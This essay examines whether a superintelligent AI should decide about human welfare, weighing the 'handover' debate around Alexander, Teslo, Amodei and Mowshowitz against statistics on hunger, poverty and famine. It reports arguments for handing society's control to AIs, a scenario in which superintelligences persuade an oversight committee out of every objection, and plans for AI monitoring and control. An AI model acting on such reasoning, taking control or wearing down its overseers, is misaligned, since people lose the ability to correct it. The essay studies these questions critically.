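# Should a superintelligent AI be trusted to decide about human welfare, given the record of human institutions?

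## The argument for letting a superintelligent AI decide, and who accepts it

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly all intellectual work. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, use a slightly stricter definition, under which the system must substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. The leading AI companies openly aim to build systems smarter than humans. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicts that they will probably succeed within one to ten years. People would then have to settle what such a system may decide, and whether that includes matters of food, health and poverty.

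Some argue that a superintelligent AI should be trusted to decide about human welfare. Governments, markets, aid agencies, courts and other human institutions have left a great deal of avoidable suffering, and a far more capable decision-maker might leave less. Others answer that the AI might pursue the wrong goal, or that better results would not give it the right to decide.

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. Theories differ on whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as health and friendship. Nobody can measure welfare directly, so a ministry that wants to raise it tracks a proxy, which is something measurable, usually income, calories or years of life. A decision-maker's objective is what it is actually trying to bring about, which may be welfare, the proxy, or something else, such as re-election. Alignment is the degree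 to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend or value. Legitimacy is what makes a decision-maker's power rightful, and a ruler can be effective or even popular without it.

### Advice, delegation and handover

AI can advise legislators, who still cast the votes. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the French government built an AI model to help its Parliament consider amendments. In the United States, a fifth of state legislative staff reported using AI.

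People can also delegate decisions to an AI while keeping the power to overrule it or take the decisions back. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI make many decisions about patients' care because the evidence suggests it makes them better than doctors and nurses do. As long as a doctor can cancel a prescription and the hospital can go back to how it worked before, the hospital has only delegated these decisions.

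An AI can also be the real decision-maker because nobody can overrule it in practice. The draft takes an example from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group, in which an army of superintelligences formally obeys a human Oversight Committee. The committee can object but no longer does, because whenever it objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why it was wrong and the members came round, having achieved only a delay. The draft compares this to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but the Vizier's thinking is the better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

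A country can slide from delegation into the child king's position without any change in the law, and readers of the draft found the boundaries unclear. One wondered about a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings, which begins to look like a disguised way of giving the decisions away. Another noted that a company's employees could destroy it if they all chose to, yet nobody would say the shareholders have handed over their power. That reader preferred to ask how much oversight exists, how carefully people have designed the checks, and whether one AI or many competing ones hold the power. This seems the better test, because the value of a legal power to overrule depends on what the overseers know and are willing to do.

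The draft also distinguishes trusting an AI from letting it decide. People trust an AI when they put it in a position where it could seize control if it chose. They let it decide when, in practice, it makes the choices and they merely approve them. For example, a charity's board might interview a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but who has different values and a greater taste for risk, and would take the charity somewhere the board never intended. An AI could likewise be honest and obedient and still be the wrong one to put in charge.

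"Handover" here means that people deliberately give control of society to AI systems they believe are aligned, because they expect this to serve human interests.

### The argument in four premises

The case for letting a superintelligent AI decide about welfare needs four premises:

1. **Record.** Human institutions fail badly: they leave people hungry, sick and poor when they could have prevented it.
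2. **Capability.** A superintelligent AI could do much better.
3. **Aim.** It would pursue the right goal, people's welfare, and not a proxy or something else.
4. **Authority.** Better results justify letting it decide.

Historical statistics on hunger, disease and poverty bear on the premise about the human record. They must cover successes as well as failures, and they can't show what a different decision-maker would have done in the same circumstances. The closest evidence on capability comes from automated systems that welfare agencies already use and from experiments comparing AI decisions with human ones. These systems are all well short of superintelligence, so the evidence may overstate or understate what a superintelligent AI could do. The evidence on aim comes from mathematical work on what happens when a powerful optimiser maximises an imperfect proxy, and from tests of how current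 models behave when researchers give them goals. Authority is a question for moral and political philosophy, because surveys can measure whether people would accept an AI's decisions but not whether its authority would be legitimate.

The premises also depend on one another. Greater capability helps only if the aim premise holds, since a system with the wrong goal does more damage the more capable it is. Bensinger and colleagues, whose essay sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think a superintelligence would very likely have the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's methods. The institutions with the poor record would also be the ones to license the AI, approve its objective and certify that it is safe, so the worse one thinks of them, the less one can trust their certification. Finally, a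 person can accept the premises about record, capability and aim and still reject the conclusion, on the ground that doing something well does not give anyone the right to rule.

### Alexander's five proposals and Teslo's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against Against Handover*, an essay that separates two ideas critics tend to lump together (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if that means overriding human interests. The writer Ginevra Davis, for example, has called humanity a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. The other idea, handover, which Alexander finds plausible, puts human interests first and holds that giving aligned AIs control may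 be the best way to serve them.

Parekh offers five versions, placed on a scale that starts from human control as it is today: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Kemalism is the founding doctrine of the Turkish republic, whose army for decades regarded itself as the doctrine's guardian and more than once removed an elected government. Claude is an AI model made by the company Anthropic. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

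In the version called "God", people would hand over everything once they had built a godlike AI and determined to their own satisfaction that it was fully aligned. Alexander suggests they might then simply prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes this to be the version Alexander favours, though she adds that she may have misunderstood him. The two conditions assume that the AI is capable and has the right aims, but they leave open whether anyone could ever know that it had met them, and whether meeting them would be enough.

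Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, does not see how people could ever establish that a superintelligent AI is benevolent. Nor does she see what democracy would mean under its rule, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also worries about what happens to human welfare if AI permanently replaces human labour. She has found no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another, and the promised utopia looks to her much closer to a dystopia. This objection would stand even if the AI kept everybody fed and healthy, because it rests on the view that being comfortably looked after is not enough for a life to go well.

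Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is a newcomer's impression from a few weeks of conversation, and it combines people who welcome rule by a benevolent AI with people who are only resigned to it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the figure as the share that supports handover, which goes further than her evidence does. The first person Teslo quotes, an employee of a large AI company, told her that AI rule was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence exists and preferred it to everyone dying.

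### What AI 2040 would hand over

Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover available. *AI 2040*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, is a year-by-year story of governments making good choices. In their announcement post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which Alexander explains the plan and gives his own opinion of it, describes a fictional scenario where the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, 98.5 per cent of which could be found by the plan's estimate. All these chips go into data centres that each side can audit. The countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about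 as able as the greatest human experts, and plan to spend roughly ten years using those systems to work out how to align stronger ones. Until that work succeeds, safety depends on confining the AIs to guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and people investigate anything suspicious.

The handover comes after that, around 2040 in the story, and only once people are "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned. Even then, the AIs take over only what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, while humans keep the policy layer. The American president and the Chinese leader go on making day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI controls the missiles and would refuse if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch for no reason. The scenario allows for a further delay to superintelligence if aligning it takes longer, and Alexander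 would wait until 2100 if the AIs asked for that much time.

This is a much narrower transfer than "arrange the world as you see fit", and it rests on a different complaint about human beings. The plan is the most detailed handover plan in circulation, and its reasons for handing over are that treaties collapse, governments cheat on them and somebody may start a nuclear war. Hunger and poverty are not among the reasons, and in the story people have largely dealt with both before the handover, while the AIs are still advising. Forecasting systems help voters and politicians see which policies would work, and electorates then vote themselves a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035. Alexander calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy", and it depends on double-digit and even triple-digit annual economic growth.

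An AI that holds the final say over nuclear weapons has received complete trust, in the terms of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, even if presidents still set the tax rate. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the decade before superintelligence as keeping the whole process reversible. Once the AIs control the missiles, humans could reverse the process only if the AIs agreed.

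### The quarrel over Anthropic

Many people who expect a handover to AI do not argue for it. In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball says he despises this consensus and thinks its adherents have misjudged the pace of change. In his view, if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He accepts that he would be proved wrong if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, and that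 many founding principles of liberalism might then have to be abandoned.

Ball's evidence, which concerns speed, gives some reason to doubt that humans are about to lose control, but it doesn't address whether they ought to give it up. He published the lecture in *The Silent Consensus* on OpenAI's website (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views are his and not necessarily the company's.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. The reasoning she attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others is close to the four premises. On this view, if an AI has shown that it cures diseases and averts disasters more reliably than people do,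 withholding control from it is unreasonable and perhaps wrong, much as proponents say human driving will be once self-driving cars are safer. Mills also cited an old company slide whose vision for a better world was a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei's past remarks, as she collected them, are mixed. In February he told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said that in many cases humans will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to rules that might derive from human values. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

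Rival executives publicly opposed handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with such a handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Castro, he compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. He thus rejects the authority premise, and his objection applies however well the AI performs. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing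 unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

He replies mainly by distinguishing between governing society, which he does not want AI to do, and completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks letting AI complete whole tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and expects it to save lives. He would still slow or stop some automation, for instance where it threatens severe job losses or lets AI build its successors without enough human supervision.

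Some decisions are clearly tasks and others are clearly acts of government, but most decisions about welfare fall somewhere in between. Working out the cheapest route for a convoy of grain is a task. Choosing which of two hungry districts receives the grain can look like one too, but it settles whose need counts for more, and people ordinarily expect a government to answer for that. A state could automate many such decisions one at a time, each for good reasons, and hand over a large part of governing without anyone having proposed it.

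Commentators disagree about whether to take the denial at face value. Williams does not, and infers support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. According to Parekh, Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide, which dates from 2023, ever went through full corporate approval. Mowshowitz and Williams could both be right, since Mowshowitz addresses Amodei's stated view, while Williams relies on what his colleagues say and what his essays seem to imply. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed handover.

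### Whether there is an alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the lack of any other plan matters more than the dispute over who favours handover. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted, but they talk about human agency and democratic processes and hope that somebody, perhaps the AIs themselves, will work out the details. He sums this up as "The Plan is No Plan". Apart from not building superintelligence at all, he says, every alternative he has examined either involves something worse or is too unstable to last.

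In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon gives a reason for the instability. Opposing handover in principle is easy, roon writes, but betting on AI has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success. Organisations therefore end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever they first set out to do. If that is right, a company or country that insists on human decisions will lose ground to one that does not, and Ball's condition for admitting he was wrong will be met.

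Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has offered the most developed reply among those Mowshowitz discusses. He proposes that people use AI to monitor and control AI, and keep aligned systems so far ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones could never endanger the world. Barak concedes that this will not happen on the current path. The plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and by Mowshowitz's account Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. *AI 2040* includes such a limit, but it requires an agreement between Washington and Beijing that nobody has yet negotiated, and the scenario still ends in a partial handover to AI.

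Mowshowitz argues by elimination, so his conclusion holds only until someone produces a better plan, and he says it would be really good if someone did. He claims only that humans could not stay in control of a superintelligence for long, so his argument would work even if governments and aid agencies had never let a child starve. The argument from the record of human institutions is more demanding, because its conclusion is that people who could keep control should give it up for the sake of those whom present arrangements fail. Its force depends first on how badly those arrangements have failed them and how avoidable the failures were.

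## What human institutions have achieved and failed to do about hunger, disease and poverty

About 645 million people did not get enough to eat in 2025. About 811 million live on less than $3 a day in 2026, and 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, the latest year with UN estimates. Most of this is avoidable, since rich countries avoid it, so criticism of human institutions is well founded. But hunger, poverty and child death were all far more common two or three generations ago, and the same governments, markets and aid agencies brought about much of the decline.

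### The long decline and the recent slowdown

The longest data series is on child mortality. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, report that more than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024. Poor countries also made progress. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reports on its page *Child survival* that 97 countries have cut their rate by at least two-thirds since 1990, and that 40 of them have low or lower-middle incomes.

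Since 2015, the decline in child mortality has slowed from 3.9 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) projects that 27.3 million more children under five will die by 2030 if current trends continue. If every country had the average death rate of high-income countries, 17.4 million of them would live. This is a good measure of avoidable deaths because high-income countries have already achieved that average rate.

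The global under-five mortality rate, the probability that a newborn dies before age five, fell from 93.5 per 1,000 live births in 1990 to 37.4 in 2024. Only about 60 countries register births and deaths well enough to calculate the rate directly. Elsewhere, interviewers ask women which of their children have survived, and UN statisticians fit a smooth curve to the answers. The 20 countries with the highest death rates account for 44 per cent of the deaths but only 11 per cent of the data, so the estimates are least certain where children are most likely to die.

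Extreme poverty has fallen just as far. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) estimates that around 60 per cent of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950 and about 10 per cent are today. The number of extremely poor people fell from 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, and the World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes this largely to economic growth in East and South Asia.

The poverty line is $3 per person per day in 2021 prices, adjusted so that a dollar buys the same amount in every country. It was $2.15 until June 2025, when the World Bank raised it, mostly because the national poverty lines it is based on had risen. The estimates come from household surveys of what people consume or earn. For years without surveys, economists assume that the poor share in national growth, and the results for the 1950s depend heavily on that assumption. Even recent estimates can change substantially,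 as when the World Bank added one new survey from Pakistan and its estimate of the number of poor people in the surrounding region rose by 21 million.

The global poverty rate has not changed since 2019. If poverty had kept falling as fast as it did from 2000 to 2013, 243 million fewer people would be poor today, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). More than half of the extremely poor now live in countries where poverty has risen over the past ten years. Mahler calculates that if every country stays on its present path, the global rate will rise back to around 15 per cent by 2050, partly because populations are growing fastest where poverty is highest.

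Hunger is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what everyone eats. According to *Measuring hunger, food security and food consumption*, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates hunger in each country from three numbers: the average energy in people's diets, how unequally people share it, and the minimum that an average person needs for a healthy, active life. FAO uses the first two to estimate how many people eat how much. The hunger rate, which FAO calls the prevalence of undernourishment, is the estimated share of people who eat less than the minimum. A country with plenty of food on average can therefore have a high hunger rate if the food is shared unequally.

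WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026) reports that an estimated 7.8 per cent of the world's people were hungry in 2025, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022. The number of hungry people fell by 14 million in the last year, but that is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which a United Nations briefing put at 608 to 696 million for 2025. Three years of decline are better evidence than any single year's change. The rate is now slightly lower than in 2015, but Gallup's *Global Hunger, Food Insecurity Continue to Fall* reports that about 50 million more people are hungry because the population has grown. In Africa, one person in five is hungry.

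Over a longer period, hunger in developing countries fell from one person in three in 1970 to 12 per cent in 2015, according to FAO figures cited by Our World in Data. Our World in Data's *Share of people who are undernourished in developing countries* explains that the 1970 figure is a rough one, the average of two FAO estimates, and that FAO has since changed its method and dropped the series.

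These measures are only proxies for welfare, and the hunger rate counts only calories. In 2021 a healthy diet cost $3.44 a day, more than the $3 poverty line in the same year's prices, so a person just above the line could not have bought one even with all her money. A government judged only by its hunger rate could lower that rate with cheap starch. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

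### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. In May 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated.

When WHO began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, 10 to 15 million people a year were catching the disease and about two million were dying of it. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country, but in crowded places smallpox could keep spreading among the rest. At the end of 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everybody in eastern Nigeria, so he asked missionaries with radios to report cases and vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreaks stopped, though most of the region was still unvaccinated,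 and finding and containing cases became the campaign's main method.

Freeze-dried vaccine, which survived tropical heat, also helped, as did a cheap forked needle that made each dose go further and took only minutes to learn to use. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union, which had proposed global eradication in 1958, donated huge amounts of vaccine, and the United States sent money and epidemiologists. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid around two-thirds of it.

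Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. The virus lived only in humans, its rash was visible to anyone, and one vaccination protected people for years. Malaria had none of these advantages. WHO launched a campaign to eradicate it in 1955 and gave up in 1969. The eradication of smallpox also came very late. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, so everyone who died of smallpox in the 20th century died of a disease that doctors already knew how to prevent. For most of that time, the world lacked an organisation able and willing to take the vaccine to everyone.

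### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to rapidly industrialise the country and collectivise its farms. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* uses a figure of about 30 million. By its estimates, all famines since 1970 have together killed fewer than nine million people.

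In a 2010 working paper, Meng and colleagues calculated that China's food production in 1959, during the famine, was almost three times what the population needed to survive. They also found that regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates during the famine, though such regions normally have fewer deaths.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain the famine by how the state took grain. Officials set each region's quota according to the harvest they expected, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quota when the actual harvest came in. Suppose a villager needs 100 units of grain and the planners mean to leave everyone 150. A rich region expects to grow 300 per person, so its quota is 150. A poor region expects 170, so its quota is 20. Both harvests then come in a fifth below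 expectations. The rich region grows 240, hands over 150 and keeps 90. The poor region grows 136, hands over 20 and keeps 116. If the regions have equal populations, there are 103 units per villager, enough to feed everyone, but the half who live in the rich region starve.

During China's Great Famine, villages kept enough grain on average to prevent a severe famine, but the amounts differed greatly from place to place. "The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" concludes that the unusual pattern of deaths could not have occurred without inflexible grain quotas, and that the quotas contributed substantially to the death toll. It does not treat them as the only cause. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and those who reported shortages risked punishment. Mao dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after he criticised the Great Leap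 in the summer of 1959. After that, few people in government had any reason to pass on bad news, and the state went on exporting grain.

### Famine, democracy and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in 1999 that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy" (quoted in Our World in Data's *Famines*, 2013). He gave two reasons, neither of which applied in China under Mao. Governments that face elections have a strong motive to stop a famine, and a free press makes sure that they and the voters hear about it.

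Our World in Data tested whether famines happen in democracies by listing famines since the 1860s with at least a thousand deaths and sorting them by type of government. Three occurred in countries that its index scored as democracies. One struck St Lawrence Island in 1878, a remote part of Alaska whose Yupik inhabitants had little contact with the rest of the United States. Another struck southern Sudan in 1988, during a civil war and two years after an election in which voting was not held for most southern seats. The third was in the Indian state of Maharashtra during the drought of 1972 and 1973. India was certainly a democracy, but scholars disagree about whether Maharashtra's death rate rose at all.

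Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer raise the more serious objection that a thousand-death threshold leaves out droughts that killed fewer people in working democracies. A government that needs votes may gain them by letting a small minority starve and spending the money on a larger group. Elections also do less about hunger that never makes the news. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of the whole Chinese famine every eight years or so.

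Democracies also tend to be richer, with better roads and hospitals, which must explain some of their good record on famine. India is the best evidence for Sen because it stayed poor for decades after independence and still had no famine on the scale of the one in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. Sen's explanation is that voters can remove a government that lets people starve, and the government knows it. An AI that nobody could remove would need some other reason to prevent famine.

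### The aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the new US administration froze most foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency. Cavalcanti and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the consequences in *The Lancet* that summer. They used data on 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021 to estimate how death rates varied with USAID funding per person, adjusting for differences in population, economic conditions and health care. High funding was associated with 15 per cent fewer deaths overall and 32 per cent fewer among children under five, which implied that the agency had prevented about 92 million deaths over the 21 years.

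They then simulated each country's population up to 2030, with and without the cuts. In the simulations, the cuts led to about 14 million extra deaths (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including those of 4.5 million young children.

These numbers could easily be too high. American money often reached a country at the same time as money from other donors and a bigger effort by its own health ministry, and a statistical model of this kind can attribute the combined effect to USAID. The forecast also depends on how long the cuts last and how much of the money others replace. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, instead multiplied the spending on each type of programme by an estimate of the lives saved per dollar. In March 2025 they estimated that American aid as a whole saved roughly 3.3 million lives a year, half of them through HIV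 treatment. They later estimated that the fall in spending during 2025 had caused between half a million and a million deaths, while the *Lancet* forecast averages more than two million a year.

The US government rejects the charge. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told Congress in May 2025 that no children were dying on his watch. His claim is hard to reconcile with either method, or with reports from aid agencies. In Nutrition Insight's *Global hunger eases but healthy diet costs stall women's and children's nutrition* (2026), Action Against Hunger said that aid cuts had forced it to shed more than 60 per cent of its staff and scale back over 40 per cent of its nutrition sites. But nobody has counted the dead, and the cuts have made counting harder. USAID paid for many of the household surveys behind the child mortality figures, and the World Peace Foundation recorded in February 2025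 that the website of the agency's famine early-warning network was offline.

### Which failures greater intelligence would remove

People still die because nobody knows how to save them cheaply. Premature birth causes 18 per cent of deaths among children under five, more than any other single cause. The death rate from it has fallen by only 32 per cent since 2000, while the death rate from diarrhoea among children older than a month has fallen by 75 per cent. A superintelligent researcher would probably do the most good by finding treatments that don't yet exist, such as a better malaria vaccine or a way to keep premature babies alive without a well-equipped hospital. New knowledge can also make up for weak institutions. The forked needle, for example, let people with almost no training vaccinate a village.

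A lack of knowledge can't explain most of the child deaths, though. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) describes most of them as preventable with proven, low-cost measures and decent health care. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from UN IGME, the UN group that produces the estimates, likewise says the tools exist but need to reach far more children, far faster.

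In other cases each person behaves sensibly and the result is a disaster. Bangladesh suffered a famine in 1974 although the food available per person had not fallen. Floods led households and traders to expect a shortage, so they bought and stored rice, and the price rose beyond what the poor could pay. Better forecasts might have prevented this if people had believed them. Better transport has helped elsewhere. Our World in Data compares two famines in northern China that began with similar weather. The one in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people, and the one in the 1920s, after railways were built, killed half a million. An AI that could predict shortages and direct supplies might reduce famine deaths further, and it could do so as an adviser.

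Advice is much less useful where the people in charge gain from the failure. Mahler looked at the 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050. All but ten suffer from at least one of conflict, poor economic management and high levels of corruption, and seven, including Sudan, Haiti and Yemen, suffer from all three. Better advice would not stop a minister from stealing from the health budget, but an AI that controlled the money could bypass him. The case for letting an AI decide is therefore stronger here than the case for consulting one. The AI would still have to get control from the minister, and people would need some reason to think that its own aims were better than his.

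Some people starve because those with power don't care about them or want them dead. Nazi Germany planned to feed its army by starving the occupied Soviet Union. It carried out only part of the plan, which still caused more than 4.5 million famine deaths. In Somalia in 2011, the armed group al-Shabaab blocked food aid to starving people. The famine scholar Stephen Devereux observes that during the 20th century the world gained the capacity to guarantee everyone food, while governments gained a greater capacity to kill by policy. Whether greater capability has saved lives or taken them has depended on who had it and what they wanted. Famine disappeared from most of the world during that century, but some of the worst famines on record also occurred then.

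The cost of ending hunger also suggests that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle. Ceres2030, a research project, estimated in 2020 that an extra $33 billion a year until 2030 would free about 490 million people from hunger and double the incomes of 545 million small farmers. A 2015 estimate by three UN agencies was higher, at about $265 billion a year, because it included cash support for everyone in extreme poverty. Even that is about a quarter of one per cent of the world's annual output, which is well over $100 trillion. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024. However, neither sum would end the wars, and much of today's hunger is in places where fighting keeps food out. A quarter of the world's babies are born in fragile or conflict-affected countries, and half of all deaths of children under five occur there.

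The record is bad, but the failures that superior intelligence would most obviously fix are a minority. Fixing the others would require people to spend modest sums on strangers, stop a war or give up a corrupt income. A superintelligence might be extremely good at persuading or forcing people to do these things. Those are powers over people, and whether it should have them is a separate question from whether it could find a cure for malaria.

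### Amodei's forecast and Hayek's objection

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known optimistic forecast by the head of an AI company. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. Most infectious diseases would then become preventable or treatable. He is more tentative about poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per head within a decade.

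Amodei concedes that cells and animals grow at their own speed however clever the experimenter is, that some data do not exist, and that some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and corruption also slow progress, and people may refuse the treatments. He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine for these reasons. He also doubts that an AI could solve what economists call the socialist calculation problem, and thinks governments should not hand over their economic policy to one even if it could.

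The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a planner without market prices could not work out which use of steel or land was worth most. Friedrich Hayek gave the argument its best-known form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. It consists of millions of facts about particular times and places, for example that a machine is idle, a field drains badly, or a customer would accept a substitute. Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin goes up, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why.

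The Chinese famine of 1959-61 illustrates this well. Villagers knew how bad the harvest was, but the planners did not, and their rules gave them no way to respond in time. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called a working paper on the famine a very good applied study of Mises and Hayek.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who opposed Hayek in this debate, thought that technology had settled it. In a 1967 essay he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, and said that a modern computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second. This doesn't answer Hayek, who thought the difficulty lay in getting the numbers for those equations, not in solving them. A superintelligence could get some of those numbers. It could measure a harvest from satellite images without asking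 a frightened official, and it could have corrected China's quotas within weeks. Finding out what people want is harder, because much of that knowledge exists only once people choose, and they have reason to misreport their needs to anyone who hands out goods based on those reports. An AI in charge might well decide to leave most of the economy to markets, in which case Hayek's argument would limit how it should govern but not settle whether it should.

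Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object to forecasts like Amodei's on other grounds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A medical trial can show whether a vaccine works, but most decisions about poverty are more like judging whether a land reform was good for a village, which is an open-ended question.

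Amodei also lists human obstacles, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ over how fast a very capable AI would find ways around those obstacles, and the history of smallpox partly supports each side. The vaccine took more than 170 years to reach everyone who needed it, the kind of delay that Kapoor and his colleagues have in mind. But once a campaign had good tools, a good method and steady support, it eradicated the disease in about ten years. Amodei's forecast for disease seems reasonable wherever those conditions hold. His growth figures depend on the same conditions holding in countries such as Sudan and Haiti, and he gives little reason to expect that.

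### Real institutions and ideal ones

Even a terrible record would not by itself show that an AI should take over. The economist Harold Demsetz explained why in a 1969 article about research funding. Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in research because inventors cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries, and that governments should therefore pay for more of it. Demsetz replied that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal. He called this the "nirvana approach". People who take it conclude that another arrangement would be better because the existing one is imperfect, without asking how the other would work in practice. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with real alternatives, including the faults of both.

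The same criticism applies to the argument from the human record when it compares actual governments with an AI that knows everything, wants the right things and makes no mistakes. The real alternative would be a particular system built by a company under commercial pressure. It would learn about the poor from surveys that are least complete where most children die, and governments with the record described here would have approved it. Defenders of human rule make the reverse mistake if they compare a flawed AI with a democracy in which voters are well informed and every minority's interests count.

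People who argue for trusting a superintelligent AI because human institutions have failed could answer that nobody can observe its faults yet because it doesn't exist, and that refusing to consider anything untried would have ruled out every reform in history, including democracy. That is fair, but the comparison also needs evidence about AI, because the record of human institutions covers only one side of it.

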